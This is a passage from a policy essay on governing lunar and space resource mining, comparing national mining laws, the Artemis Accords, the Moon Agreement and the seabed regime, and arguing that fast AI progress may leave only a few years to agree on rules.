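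| Luxembourg, 2017 | Space resources "are capable of being owned" | The ministers for the economy and space | Written authorisation for each mission; Luxembourg's international obligations |
| United Arab Emirates, 2019 | Ownership of extracted material | The national space agency | Special permit; continuing supervision; environmental assessment |
| Japan, 2021 | The operator owns what it extracts under an approved plan | The prime minister | Approval of the mining plan together with the spacecraft permit; space treaties |

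These laws all require some form of state permission, as Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty does, and differ mainly in how much of the procedure the legislature specified. None of them lets a company own land on a celestial body.

The American act grants the clearest property right but sets out the least procedure. Congress told the president to promote commercial recovery and discourage government barriers to it, but left open which agency should supervise and asked for a report on the question within 180 days. The Federal Aviation Administration reviews payloads before launch but does not supervise what a robot does on the Moon. This gap is awkward in a law meant to provide certainty, because a company may know that it will own the ice it extracts but not whose permission it needs to extract it.

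The act's definitions are also odd. It defines a space resource as an abiotic resource "in situ" (still in place), and an article in The Space Review argues that this covers land itself. The right probably applies only to a resource "obtained", and standing on land is not obtaining it, but a court would have to decide that.

Luxembourg's law is more complete. Under the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Law of July 20th 2017* (2017), nobody may explore or use space resources without written authorisation, and an operator may not obtain it for someone else. The government had to amend an earlier draft after its Council of State, which advises on legislation, gave a negative opinion. The official English text says that resources can be "owned". The Space Review's *Luxembourg's law on space resources rests on a contentious relationship* translates the same article as "capable of being appropriated",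 which is close to the wording of Article II's ban on national appropriation.

Павлова and Ключникова stress that the Emirati law clearly defines the permitted activities, which include exploring for, extracting and using resources. Opinio Juris' *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements* (2025) adds that the law requires an environmental impact assessment. In 2025, UN negotiators still had that condition in brackets, meaning they had not yet agreed on it.

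Japan's act covers water, minerals and other natural resources in space, including on the Moon, and took effect on 23 December 2021, according to the Library of Congress' *Japan* (2021). Part of the act's purpose is to implement the space treaties smoothly, according to Article 1 in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Promotion of Business Activities* (2021). The government publishes each approved plan, including where and how the company will dig, unless publication would unfairly harm the company. When COPUOS members could not agree in 2025 on a duty to give notice before digging, Japan already had something close to it in law.

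The Brazilian and Italian provisions are part of general space laws. Italy's law sets up a national registry of space objects, requires operators to ensure sustainability, and deals with resources in Article 4.

Such laws are difficult to rely on partly because a company can choose among them. In 2021 ispace listed offices in Tokyo, Denver and Luxembourg, so it was present in three of the countries in the table. A government that adds a costly environmental condition may lose applicants to other countries. But the licensing state is internationally responsible for what its companies do, so it has some reason to avoid careless licences, which could become expensive for it. It is hard to tell how much this matters because no one has yet caused an expensive accident on the Moon.

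Even so, national law is the only one of the three tracks that has produced mining rules binding on companies. If transformative AI arrived by 2030, a legislature could still tighten its licensing conditions in time, but it is less certain that states could agree on a treaty by then.

### The first sales and the first licence

In December 2020, NASA awarded four companies contracts for lunar soil worth $25,001 in total. One of them, Lunar Outpost of Colorado, had bid $1. Each company was to collect some soil, photograph it and transfer ownership to NASA on the Moon, without having to bring it back to Earth.

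NASA's contracts were meant to establish that a company can extract lunar material and sell it. The agency had little scientific use for soil that it could not examine. Two companies in the ispace group held NASA contracts, and in November 2022 Japan gave ispace the first licence under its 2021 act so that the company could carry out its sale.

Collecting the soil has been harder than getting permission to collect it, and by the middle of 2025 none of the four companies had delivered any. The first ispace lander crashed in April 2023 and the second in June 2025. Lunar Outpost's rover reached the Moon in March 2025, but its lander ended up on its side and the rover never drove out. The fourth company, Masten Space Systems, went bankrupt in 2022.

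These are precedents for contracts and licences, but not yet for extraction. They show that a government can process an application under its mining law. They are weak evidence about a market, because the buyer was a government that wanted the precedent and paid only a token dollar for the soil.

### Three companies at one crater

In the example of the icy crater near the lunar south pole, the first company might have a license from Luxembourg and the second a license from Japan, two of the eight original signatories of the Accords. A third company might then arrive with permission from China.

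| | Luxembourg's company | Japan's company | China's company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | Applies through Luxembourg | Applies through Japan | Applies through China |
| National mining law | 2017 law and the terms of its authorisation | 2021 act and its approved plan | None of the six; whatever China requires |
| Artemis Accords | Only if it works for a signatory's agency, or its licence includes them | The same | Do not apply |

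A Luxembourg company that mines ice in space would own it under Luxembourg law. A Japanese court would probably accept that ownership, because Japan grants its own companies an equivalent right. A Chinese court would have no obligation to accept it, but this may matter little if the company sells propellant made from the ice only to customers in countries that recognize its ownership.

Neither national law gives its company priority over the other at the crater. Luxembourg's ministers cannot stop the Japanese government from approving a plan for the same patch of ice, and the Accords have no rule for deciding which plan comes first. If Japan publishes its company's plan early, Luxembourg at least has a chance to notice the overlap and contact Japan.

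Suppose that Luxembourg's company is working for a space agency, so that the Accords apply, and Luxembourg declares a safety zone. In a round crater 2 kilometres across, a zone around the middle would cover a quarter of the floor if its radius were 500 metres, and all of it if its radius were 1 kilometre. Either radius might sound reasonable to an engineer worried about flying dust.

If the zone is reasonable, Japan has committed to give notice and coordinate before its company works inside it, but not to stay out. The two governments would probably reach an arrangement, since they are partners in a larger programme and neither wants a public quarrel. If they fail, Japan can say that the zone is too large, and no one has the authority to rule on that.

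The Chinese company has no commitment to respect the zone, but the zone may still affect China through the treaty. Luxembourg should have notified the UN Secretary-General, so China could learn exactly where the machines are and what would disturb them. China would then find it hard to maintain that it had no reason to expect harmful interference, and therefore no duty to consult under Article IX. A notice under a non-binding text can thus help to trigger a binding duty. That duty is only to consult, though, and China could declare an overlapping zone of its own.

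Suppose the Chinese robots land 200 metres away and their exhaust ruins a drill. Luxembourg could claim compensation under the 1972 Liability Convention, but for damage in space it would have to prove fault. If the Chinese company had ignored a published safety zone, that might help to prove it. If the company instead takes all the remaining ice without touching anybody's equipment, there is no damage to claim for, and neither the mining laws nor the Accords provide a remedy.

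In this example, the coalition approach works fairly well between partners, but it helps only somewhat against a careless outsider and hardly at all against one who is careful and faster.

### The countries that cannot mine yet

Critics object that coalitions and national mining laws settle the important questions before most countries can take part. The eight founding members negotiated the Accords, and later signatories add their names to a finished text. The companies that can use the mining laws are mostly in rich countries. By the time other countries develop space programmes, the best sites may already be occupied under rules they had no part in writing.

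Governments have made similar complaints for years. Павлова and Ключникова report that Roscosmos said in 2016 that the American and Luxembourg laws compromised the principle of non-appropriation. In 2019 Belgium and Greece proposed the UN working group partly because they feared that unilateral laws, each based on its own interpretation of the treaty, would lead to conflict. The 2020 executive order did not ease these concerns, since it stated that the United States does not view outer space "as a global commons".

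Supporters can point out that many of the countries that recently joined the Accords have little or no space industry and signed voluntarily. NASA (2026) welcomed Djibouti in September as the eighth African signatory. Signing gives a small country a seat in consultations with the people who are planning lunar missions. The country also keeps its vote at COPUOS, and nothing in the Accords stops it from asking for more there. Supporters would add that poor countries don't benefit from unmined ice either.

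I think this answers the charge of exclusion better than the charge of pre-emption. Botswana can join the discussion of how large a safety zone should be. But the Accords have no clause on sharing proceeds or reserving sites for latecomers, and signing in 2026 gives a country that arrives in 2045 no better claim to the crater. The country does get scientific data, but the commitment to share it covers private companies only when they are working for a signatory.

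## The case for a treaty with an international authority and shared benefits

A country that first reaches the Moon in 2045 might find the best crater already mined out, and neither the coalition's rules nor the draft UN principles would help it. Governments that want a treaty start from this problem. They think that a resource open to everyone should not go to whoever arrives first, and that only binding rules can secure a share for other countries.

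### Why a share would need binding rules

Treaty supporters don't think the first company to reach ice in a crater should keep all of it just because it arrived first. Nobody made the ice, and the company will probably have arrived first because it comes from a rich country. Supporters can point to Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, under which the use of space must benefit all countries. The Outer Space Institute's *Core Principles for Space Resource Activities* (2024), compiled from treaties and governments' statements, lists benefit to humanity as a widely shared principle. Russia went further in its *Submission on the Mandate and Purpose of the Working Group*, arguing that all countries should benefit, not only those that invested or took part.

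A voluntary promise to share benefits would disadvantage any state that kept it. If Luxembourg charged its mining companies 5% of their sales to benefit poorer countries and Japan charged nothing, companies would have a reason to apply in Japan instead. In a 2024 statement on non-binding instruments, Mexico raised a similar worry about states that comply while others do not. A treaty could set one rate for every member, so no member could attract companies by charging less.

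How much each country would receive from a treaty depends heavily on the scale of mining. Suppose lunar propellant sells for $1 billion a year and a treaty takes 3% of that. Divided equally among 190 countries, the levy would give each about $160,000 a year. If sales reached $1 trillion, each would receive about $160 million. At first, then, the valuable part of a treaty would be access to good sites, and money would matter only if extraction became very large.

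Russia's delegation also gave a reason to act early, arguing in *Выступление делегации Российской Федерации по пункту 8*, a May 2025 statement, that national mining laws would make it difficult or impossible to agree on common rules later. This seems plausible, because a government that has granted ownership to its companies would have to compensate or at least disappoint them before accepting a treaty that took some of that ownership back.

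### Five governments with different demands

The governments that speak most about international control or shared benefits want rather different things.

| Government | Binding rules | International body | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Eventually | Yes | Contributions from those who extract |
| Indonesia | Yes, as a special regime | Yes, with power to issue licences | Technology transfer to developing countries |
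| Russia | Yes, after agreed principles | Asks states to consider one | In line with effort and contribution |
| Mexico | Yes, through UN treaties | Multilateral mechanisms, no authority named | Broad sharing |
| China | Apply the existing treaties | Does not ask for one | Scientific results and data count |

Iran (2025) suggests a framework in which whoever extracts resources would contribute to a global benefit-sharing mechanism, possibly modelled on the law of the sea. It also wants safeguards against states indirectly appropriating a site by using it exclusively for a long time. Iran concedes that the present international environment may not support a binding agreement, but it still asked for "a comprehensive and legally binding framework" in its most recent statement, from April 2026 (Iran (2026)).

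Indonesia wants any new instrument to be a special regime for space resources, separate from the general rules of the Outer Space Treaty. It also wants an international body to license mining, so a company at the crater would need permission from both that body and its own government.

Russia is more cautious. It wants a control mechanism covering liability, compliance, licensing and disputes, and it asks states to consider whether a special body would be useful. A Russian diplomat told TASS that a legally binding instrument would be the best format, with principles approved by the General Assembly as an intermediate step. But Russia has also said that a fair distribution would reflect the participants' real effort and material contribution. On that basis, a country without a space programme might receive nothing, which is the outcome Iran wants to prevent.

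Mexico belongs to both camps, as a party to the Moon Agreement and a signatory of the Artemis Accords (Mexico's *Intercambio general de opiniones* (2024)). In its *Intercambio general de información sobre los instrumentos jurídicamente no vinculantes* (2022), Mexico argued that principles for the Moon must eventually be put into binding provisions. Two years later it opposed proposals to amend the existing treaties, which would leave a new treaty or wider use of the Moon Agreement as the ways to make rules binding. In May 2025 it asked that the talks take account of the Moon Agreement (Mexico's *Intercambio general de opiniones sobre posibles modelos de normas jurídicas* (2025)).

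China supports only parts of this case. It asked the working group to turn the ban on appropriation into practical rules, set standards for supervising companies, and prevent mining that exhausts a resource. It would base all of this on existing law and test whether any new rule was practical. It also argued that scientific results from space resource missions count as shared benefits, so it could claim that it already shares benefits by giving foreign researchers access to its lunar samples.

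Vylegzhanin and Muntian (2025), in *Space Resource Activities in the UN*, find that states' approaches are increasingly diverging. Of these five states, only Iran and Indonesia firmly want an international authority, and neither has landed anything on the Moon. A treaty conference would therefore begin with its supporters disagreeing about who should receive what.

### The proposal for a compliance body

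The demand for international control entered the UN draft in July 2025, as a proposed principle headed "Control". Under this principle, states should control space resource activities, monitor whether their own companies follow international law, and "consider establishing a special international body" to ensure compliance, so that mining serves the interests of all countries.

Freeland and Ahmed do not name the member that made the proposal, though the wording is close to Russia's. The working group had not discussed it in detail by then. The proposal gives the body no powers, budget or voting rules, and a government could satisfy the clause by considering the idea and rejecting it.

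The draft's disputed list of subjects for future work is more specific. It includes international licensing, monitoring, dispute settlement, a body of experts to advise COPUOS, and a rule that miners share part of what they extract with other states and scientists.

Russia mentions two existing organisations as models, and the choice would matter a great deal because their powers differ. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), whose members include the United States, China and Russia, coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. It mostly protects whoever registers first, but for some satellite services it has reserved orbital positions for every country, including those without satellites. The International Seabed Authority has more control, because it decides who may explore or mine the deep seabed and can collect payments for it.

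A body like the ITU might be enough to settle who has priority at the crater. It could register the first company's site and reserve another for latecomers without collecting any money. This arrangement would disappoint Iran but be easier for the space powers to accept.

### Article 11 of the Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement is already a treaty along these lines. Argentina proposed a draft on lunar resources in 1970, and the Soviet Union proposed a broader one in 1971. COPUOS finished the text in 1979, and the General Assembly adopted it that December. It entered into force in July 1984, after five states had ratified it.

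Article 11 of the Moon Agreement calls the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind", and the agreement also applies to the other celestial bodies in the solar system. No state, company or person may own the surface, the subsurface or resources "in place". Those last two words seem to allow ownership of ice once it has been extracted, so on this point the text is closer to the American position than to the Russian one.

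In Article 11, paragraph 5 of the agreement, the parties undertake to establish an international regime for mining "as such exploitation is about to become feasible", but the agreement does not itself create an authority. The regime's purposes, listed in paragraph 7, include orderly development, rational management and equitable sharing. The sharing must give special consideration to developing countries and to countries that contributed to exploring the Moon. Iran and Russia could each cite this provision to support their own formulas.

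Few countries have accepted even this much. Saudi Arabia signed the Artemis Accords in July 2022 and gave notice in January 2023 that it would withdraw from the Moon Agreement. Its withdrawal took effect in January 2024, leaving 17 parties. None of the 17 has made a soft landing on the Moon, and at least nine have also signed the Accords.

### If mining becomes feasible suddenly

The trigger in Article 11 does not define "feasible". It could mean that a machine can extract ice at all, or that a company can do so at a profit. If it means the first, the parties should perhaps be negotiating already, since China plans to test the use of lunar resources with its Chang'e-8 mission around 2028. If it means the second, they could wait until a company has customers.

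Under Article 18 of the Moon Agreement, one third of the parties can request a review conference, which goes ahead if a majority agrees and must consider the mining regime. With 17 parties, six would have to request the conference and nine in total would have to agree to it. They could start this process now, but the result would not bind any of the countries that have landed on the Moon.

The phrase "about to become" works only if governments see mining coming early enough to negotiate. That was a reasonable expectation in 1979, when an industry on the Moon would have needed decades of visible preparation. Transformative AI might shorten the preparation to a few years. Suppose it became clear in 2029 that robots would be mining in quantity by 2032. The Moon Agreement took 14 years from first draft to entry into force, so a second treaty begun in 2029 would, at the same pace, enter into force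 in 2043.

A sudden change would also make it harder to agree that the trigger had been reached. A government that expects rapid progress in AI would call a conference early, while one that doubts the forecasts could refuse in good faith until it saw working machines. By then some governments would have mines to protect. The agreement also does not expressly forbid its parties to mine while they wait for the regime, so delay would favour whoever was already mining.

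Supporters could answer by negotiating now and replacing the forecast with a trigger that governments can observe, such as the first application for a commercial licence or the first thousand tonnes of ice extracted. The rules for the deep seabed already include such a trigger.

### How the deep seabed regime works

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also applies the idea of common heritage to minerals on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. The convention created the International Seabed Authority. A company that wants to mine there needs a contract with the Authority and sponsorship from a member state.

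It protects latecomers by setting aside mining sites. An applicant surveys an area large enough for two mines and divides it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chooses one part and reserves it for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise. Because the applicant does not know which part it will get, it has good reason to divide the area fairly. Later rules let applicants for some minerals offer a stake in a joint venture instead. Under the same system, the first company at the crater would hand over a survey of both halves, and a country arriving in 2045 would get one half and the survey of it.

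Industrial countries disliked much of the original scheme. It would have obliged miners to transfer technology, limited production, and required governments to help finance the Authority's enterprise. The United States refused to sign. It had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, and in 1984 it reached an understanding with seven allies to avoid overlapping claims. Today's space mining laws and the Artemis Accords clearly resemble these arrangements.

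A 1994 agreement removed those obligations and gave the main investor and consumer countries enough votes to block decisions. Germany, Japan, France, Britain, China and Russia joined the convention within about three years, and it now has around 170 parties. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention.

The Authority has since granted about 30 exploration contracts, and rival claims to the same area have been rare. It has not yet authorised commercial mining because its members have not finished the regulations, known as the mining code. They still disagree about environmental standards, how much miners should pay and who should receive the money.

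In June 2021 Nauru used a clause in the 1994 agreement that gives the Authority's Council two years to complete the code once a member says that a company intends to apply. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a code, and the Council ended its July 2025 session without one too. A treaty can set a deadline that runs from an observable event, but governments may still fail to agree in time. A space treaty would therefore also need a default rule for what happens if they miss the deadline. Delay would benefit miners if that rule let mining go ahead without agreed terms, and opponents of mining if it required mining to stop.

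### The United States licenses seabed mining itself

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the government to speed up seabed mining permits under the 1980 law, including for areas beyond national jurisdiction. Within a week, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine 25,160 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed. In January 2026 the responsible US agency issued a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together.

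The 2025 application is especially awkward for the Authority because it covers a site the Authority had reserved for developing countries and then contracted to another of the same company's subsidiaries, which Nauru sponsors. The company was therefore asking Washington for permission to mine a site it held through the international system. In July 2025 the Council asked its legal and technical commission to look into possible breaches by contractors.

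The Authority still has some influence over the company. Members of the convention must not recognise seabed mineral rights acquired outside it, so a ship owner, refinery or buyer in a member country could face legal trouble. But the Authority cannot revoke an American permit. If mining starts under one, reserving the site will have protected a developing country's share only from states that accepted the system.

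### Would investors and space powers stay away?

Opponents of such a treaty say it would deter investment. A mining company would face an extra licence, payments of unknown size and perhaps decades of waiting, as the seabed companies have. The National Space Society's *Benefit Sharing of Space Development and Space Resources* (2025) argues that independent communities will eventually exist in space, and that benefit sharing must not exploit them as colonies or keep them from using local resources.

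Supporters can reply that an authority could sell companies exclusive access to a site, which they badly want. No national mining law can keep a foreign rival out of the crater, but a licence from the authority could, for a fixed area and period, if both companies' governments were members. Many investors would probably accept a 3% levy in return. Seabed miners have waited a long time, but difficult technology and uncertain metal prices account for part of the delay.

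Such a treaty would address concerns about investment well, provided that the authority can issue licences on time, but it would be less effective at securing participation. Under the 2020 American executive order, the United States rejects the Moon Agreement, and the State Department must object if anyone treats it as customary law. A treaty without the United States might also lose some signatories of the Artemis Accords whose companies hope to work on American missions.

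The 1994 agreement suggests that supporters might win over some opponents by dropping compulsory technology transfer, giving the space powers a strong vote, and charging nothing until extraction passes a high threshold. A government that thinks large-scale mining is decades away would give up little by accepting a levy that starts only then. But the United States got most of what it asked for in 1994 and still stayed out of the seabed convention.

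## The case that AI leaves only a few years to agree on rules

A government that expects large-scale mining in the 2060s can afford decades of treaty talks. Some researchers who study advanced AI think governments may have only a few years. The fullest version of their argument is in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). It has five steps:

1. Transformative AI may arrive by about 2030.
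2. It could compress decades of technical progress into a few years.
3. The first country or company to expand in space on a large scale could take a lasting lead.
4. Rules against this are easier to agree on while nobody knows who will lead.
5. Governments should therefore agree on rules before transformative AI arrives.

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that there was a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, but they do not commit to 2030. More precise dates come from forecasters who say little about space. The best known are at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems taking over AI research. Space resources come up in one of its endings, where the United States gives China's AI a share of deep space in return for cooperation. The group's later forecasts cover only AI. Most of the writing on space comes from Forethought,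 the research organisation where Moorhouse works, and from a few authors on effective altruism forums.

### When the forecasters expect advanced AI

Published dates run from 2027 to 2050 and beyond, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its dates have since become slightly earlier.

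By 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years, according to *AI 2027*. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also named an internal goal but said the company might miss it, the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

| Who | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
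| Superforecasters, same survey | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| One of Kokotajlo's co-authors, mid-2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Heads of three AI companies, by 2025 | AGI, variously defined | Within five years |
| Altman | An automated AI researcher | Internal goal of March 2028 |

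The Automated Coder could arrive in 2028 and the panel's event much later, because a company could replace its programmers years before AI could do every lawyer's and accountant's job. Neither event requires a robot that can dig. The AI Futures dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, whereas the panel's median assumes only that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. If it does, experts see a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, so their overall probability of AGI by 2039 is roughly 20%.

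On those figures, the short-timeline scenario is unlikely. But the same experts gave a 35% chance, on average, that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to agriculture's. They apparently expect very large effects before AI meets the strict definition. Since AI counts as transformative because of its effects on the economy, the 35% may be the more relevant number.

The panel may also have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

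The AI Futures Project, by contrast, predicted faster progress than has occurred. It estimates that progress since 2025 has been 70 to 90% as fast as in its scenario *AI 2027*. The group had earlier moved its forecast for autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to 2034, the Irish Examiner reported. In its newer scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments intervene. Governments shouldn't base policy on any one of these dates, but a plan that works only if transformative AI arrives after 2040 would be hard to justify.

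### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Dates near 2030 depend on AI doing more and more of the research that produces better AI. In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to prepare to slow such research if necessary. According to a report by the think tank IFP, the signatories claim that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. These employees see unreleased systems that outsiders don't, but "close" could mean one year or five.

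Estimates of the current speed-up from AI vary widely. AI Futures Project cites an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 in which staff thought AI made their coding about 4 times as fast, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. A study by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figure was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo suspects that Anthropic's employees overestimate, and puts the speed-up at 2 times.

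His simplest forecast takes the speed-up, subtracts one, and assumes that the result keeps doubling. He puts the doubling time at five months and the Automated Coder at a speed-up of 20 times. Going from 2 to 20 then takes log₂(19 ÷ 1), or about 4.2 doublings, which is 21 months. Other starting points give these results:

| Speed-up in mid-2026 | Doubling time | Time until the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
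| 4 times | 5 months | 13 months |
| 2 times | 5 months | 21 months |
| 1.04 times | 5 months | 44 months |
| 2 times | 10 months | 42 months |

Even the lowest estimate of today's speed-up gives a date in 2030. The doubling time is the weak point, because it is based on the staff surveys and the impressions of a few researchers. If the trend flattened, all four dates would be too early. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors thinks it might flatten if AI systems' honesty and judgment improve more slowly than their technical skill.

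Research also speeds up less than coding does. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes four times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.6 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated a similar speed-up, 1.7 times, for AI research labour as a whole.

AI appears to be getting better at the rest of the job. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers that test research taste, roughly the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. In Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* (2026), James Tillman argues that some models now keep improving when given far more computing power per task than they used in training. A company could therefore spend an enormous amount on one search for a better algorithm without first paying to train the model on many searches of that size.

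The evidence indicates that AI is speeding up research in 2026, but probably only modestly for research as a whole. Whether the speed-up becomes large by 2030 depends on a trend that nobody has been able to measure for long.

### Faster technology, diplomacy at the usual pace

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technical progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that in 2025 the effective cognitive labour of AI was growing more than twentyfold a year, because companies were using more computing power and better algorithms, and were getting more out of models they had already trained.

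Growth that fast quickly takes AI from a minor contributor to research to the main one. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as all human researchers. After a year of twentyfold growth it does 20% as much, and after two years it does four times as much as they do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even at half the current rate of improvement, AI's research effort could overtake that of all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade.

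They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments to speed up least. Space mining involves both kinds of work. An AI could test a thousand excavator designs in simulation in an afternoon, but someone still has to land one on the Moon and see whether the dust jams it. The time from good designs to a large fleet also depends on how fast factories and robots can multiply.

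If AI sped up technological progress, people and institutions would not speed up to match. In one thought experiment, technology advances as it did from 1925 to 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If technology moved ten times as fast, the six years scheduled for the UN working group would contain sixty years of progress. It would be as if the group had started work in 1967, before anyone had been to the Moon, and finished in 2027.

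AI could also help diplomats by drafting compromises or checking whether states comply. But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligence would greatly shorten the years it can take to negotiate new treaties and institutions. Delegations would still have to wait for instructions from their capitals, and another government could still veto a better draft.

### How a head start could last

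Countries have often turned a temporary advantage into a permanent one by taking land. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Russia, which increased its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons. Russia still draws much of its power from that land. They think a country could do something similar in space without attacking anyone, because nobody owns the resources yet.

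Tom Davidson makes the economic argument more carefully in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In his scenario, one country gets far ahead in AI and produces 90% of the world's output. The others would normally catch up once the leader ran out of new technology to discover, but they could not if the leader had meanwhile taken 90% of the solar system's resources. Davidson is less sure that a country with 60% of world output could take 90% of the resources, since that would need some winner-takes-all effect. He calls the essay speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

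Machines that build more machines might turn a short head start into a large lead. Suppose two fleets of robots compete for the ice in a crater, and one starts a year before the other. If both begin at the same size and double at the same rate, the first stays larger by a factor of two for each doubling it completes before the second starts. With a doubling time of one year, the first fleet stays twice as large and mines about two-thirds of the ice, assuming the ice runs out while both are still growing. With a doubling time of three months, it stays sixteen times as large and mines about 94%.

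*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to solar collectors built from mined asteroids and placed in orbit around the Sun. The post estimates that a rival who started four years late would need about eighty times the leader's initial investment to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader had spent $500 million.

Commenters on the post made two good objections. The first was that countries with such machines would also use them to expand industry on Earth, so the contest might be over before space mattered. The second was that no country able to start would wait four years, or even one. The author replied that a rival might still fall behind if it had no industry in space or needed its resources to survive on Earth. That is possible, but it makes a lasting lead a risk rather than the expected outcome.

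Sunlight is the largest resource these essays discuss. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that collected even a small part of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else. Principles on space resources might regulate the mining of asteroids for solar collectors but leave out the energy itself, because sunlight is not an extracted material. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay by MacAskill, points out a similar problem in the Outer Space Treaty, which usually refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies" although the other bodies contain vastly more than the Moon.

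### Bargaining before anyone knows who will lead

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the United States and China could agree now to share what the winner of an AI race gains, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Both options give the same amount on average, so the guarantee is better for a government only if it values the first fifth more than the last. That seems likely, since a government would use the first fifth for security and the last for luxuries.

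Suppose that each government regards four times the resources as only twice as good. A government with probability *p* of winning everything would then accept any guaranteed share above *p*². As the likely winner becomes clearer, that government would require a larger share and the others would accept smaller ones.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept |
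|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

An agreement is still possible when the leader is 90% sure of winning, but it will be very unequal. Waiting therefore worsens the weaker side's terms well before it makes a deal impossible.

In space, governments may already be some way down that table. A November 2026 podcast episode listed in *ForeWord* discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Launch capacity is only one part of a lead in space, and the episode also covered how rivals might respond with jamming, hacking or strikes on launch sites. But an American government that expects such a lead has less reason to accept equal shares than this argument assumes. That may partly explain why Washington sees no need for further binding agreements, although it has given other reasons.

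The promise also has to hold after somebody wins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such commitments are very hard to make credible. They suggest that AI might help, for instance if two countries could build a treaty's terms into their automated militaries in a way that each could verify. No such system exists, so an agreement made before 2030 would have to rely on ordinary incentives at first.

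Early rules could still help in another way. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if international law clearly prohibited an exclusive grab, other countries would be more likely to act against it while they still could. Today, a government protesting against a very large asteroid mine would first have to argue about what Article II means.

### Caps, expiry dates and agreed shares

The simplest proposal is to delay large-scale extraction and large claims. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest options ranging from an outright ban on owning or using space resources to a requirement for UN approval. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill adds that a ban could apply only to certain types or quantities of resources. A company could then keep selling small amounts of propellant from the crater but would need international approval to take most of the ice.

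Such a limit need not apply yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose "if... then" agreements, which would take effect only after a trigger. One possible trigger is a space economy worth 1% of Earth's, or somewhat over $1 trillion a year. Governments would have to define the space economy, since estimates usually include satellite television and navigation. The other is the start of an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, which they suggest dating from when AI has automated half of the labour of machine learning researchers. Governments would struggle to agree on when that had happened, since informed people in 2026 disagree over whether AI speeds up coding by 4% or 300%.

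Compliance with rules on space resources might be easier to check than compliance with agreements about software, because mines and rockets are visible. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* is less confident, because a company could pass off solar collectors as equipment for its asteroid mine. But it gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could manage this, and then only briefly.

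MacAskill's second proposal is that new rules should expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless governments renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every law should lapse after 19 years so that one generation could not bind the next. A more practical precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements and opened talks after five years on permanent ones, which took effect four years later. According to MacAskill, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

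Twenty years would be a long time if AI produced a century of progress in ten years. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could instead expire after the world has done a certain amount of computation, which would bring the review forward if AI advanced quickly. Whether expiry depended on time or computation, the law would need a default rule in case renewal failed, just as a treaty deadline would, because the side favoured by the default could wait.

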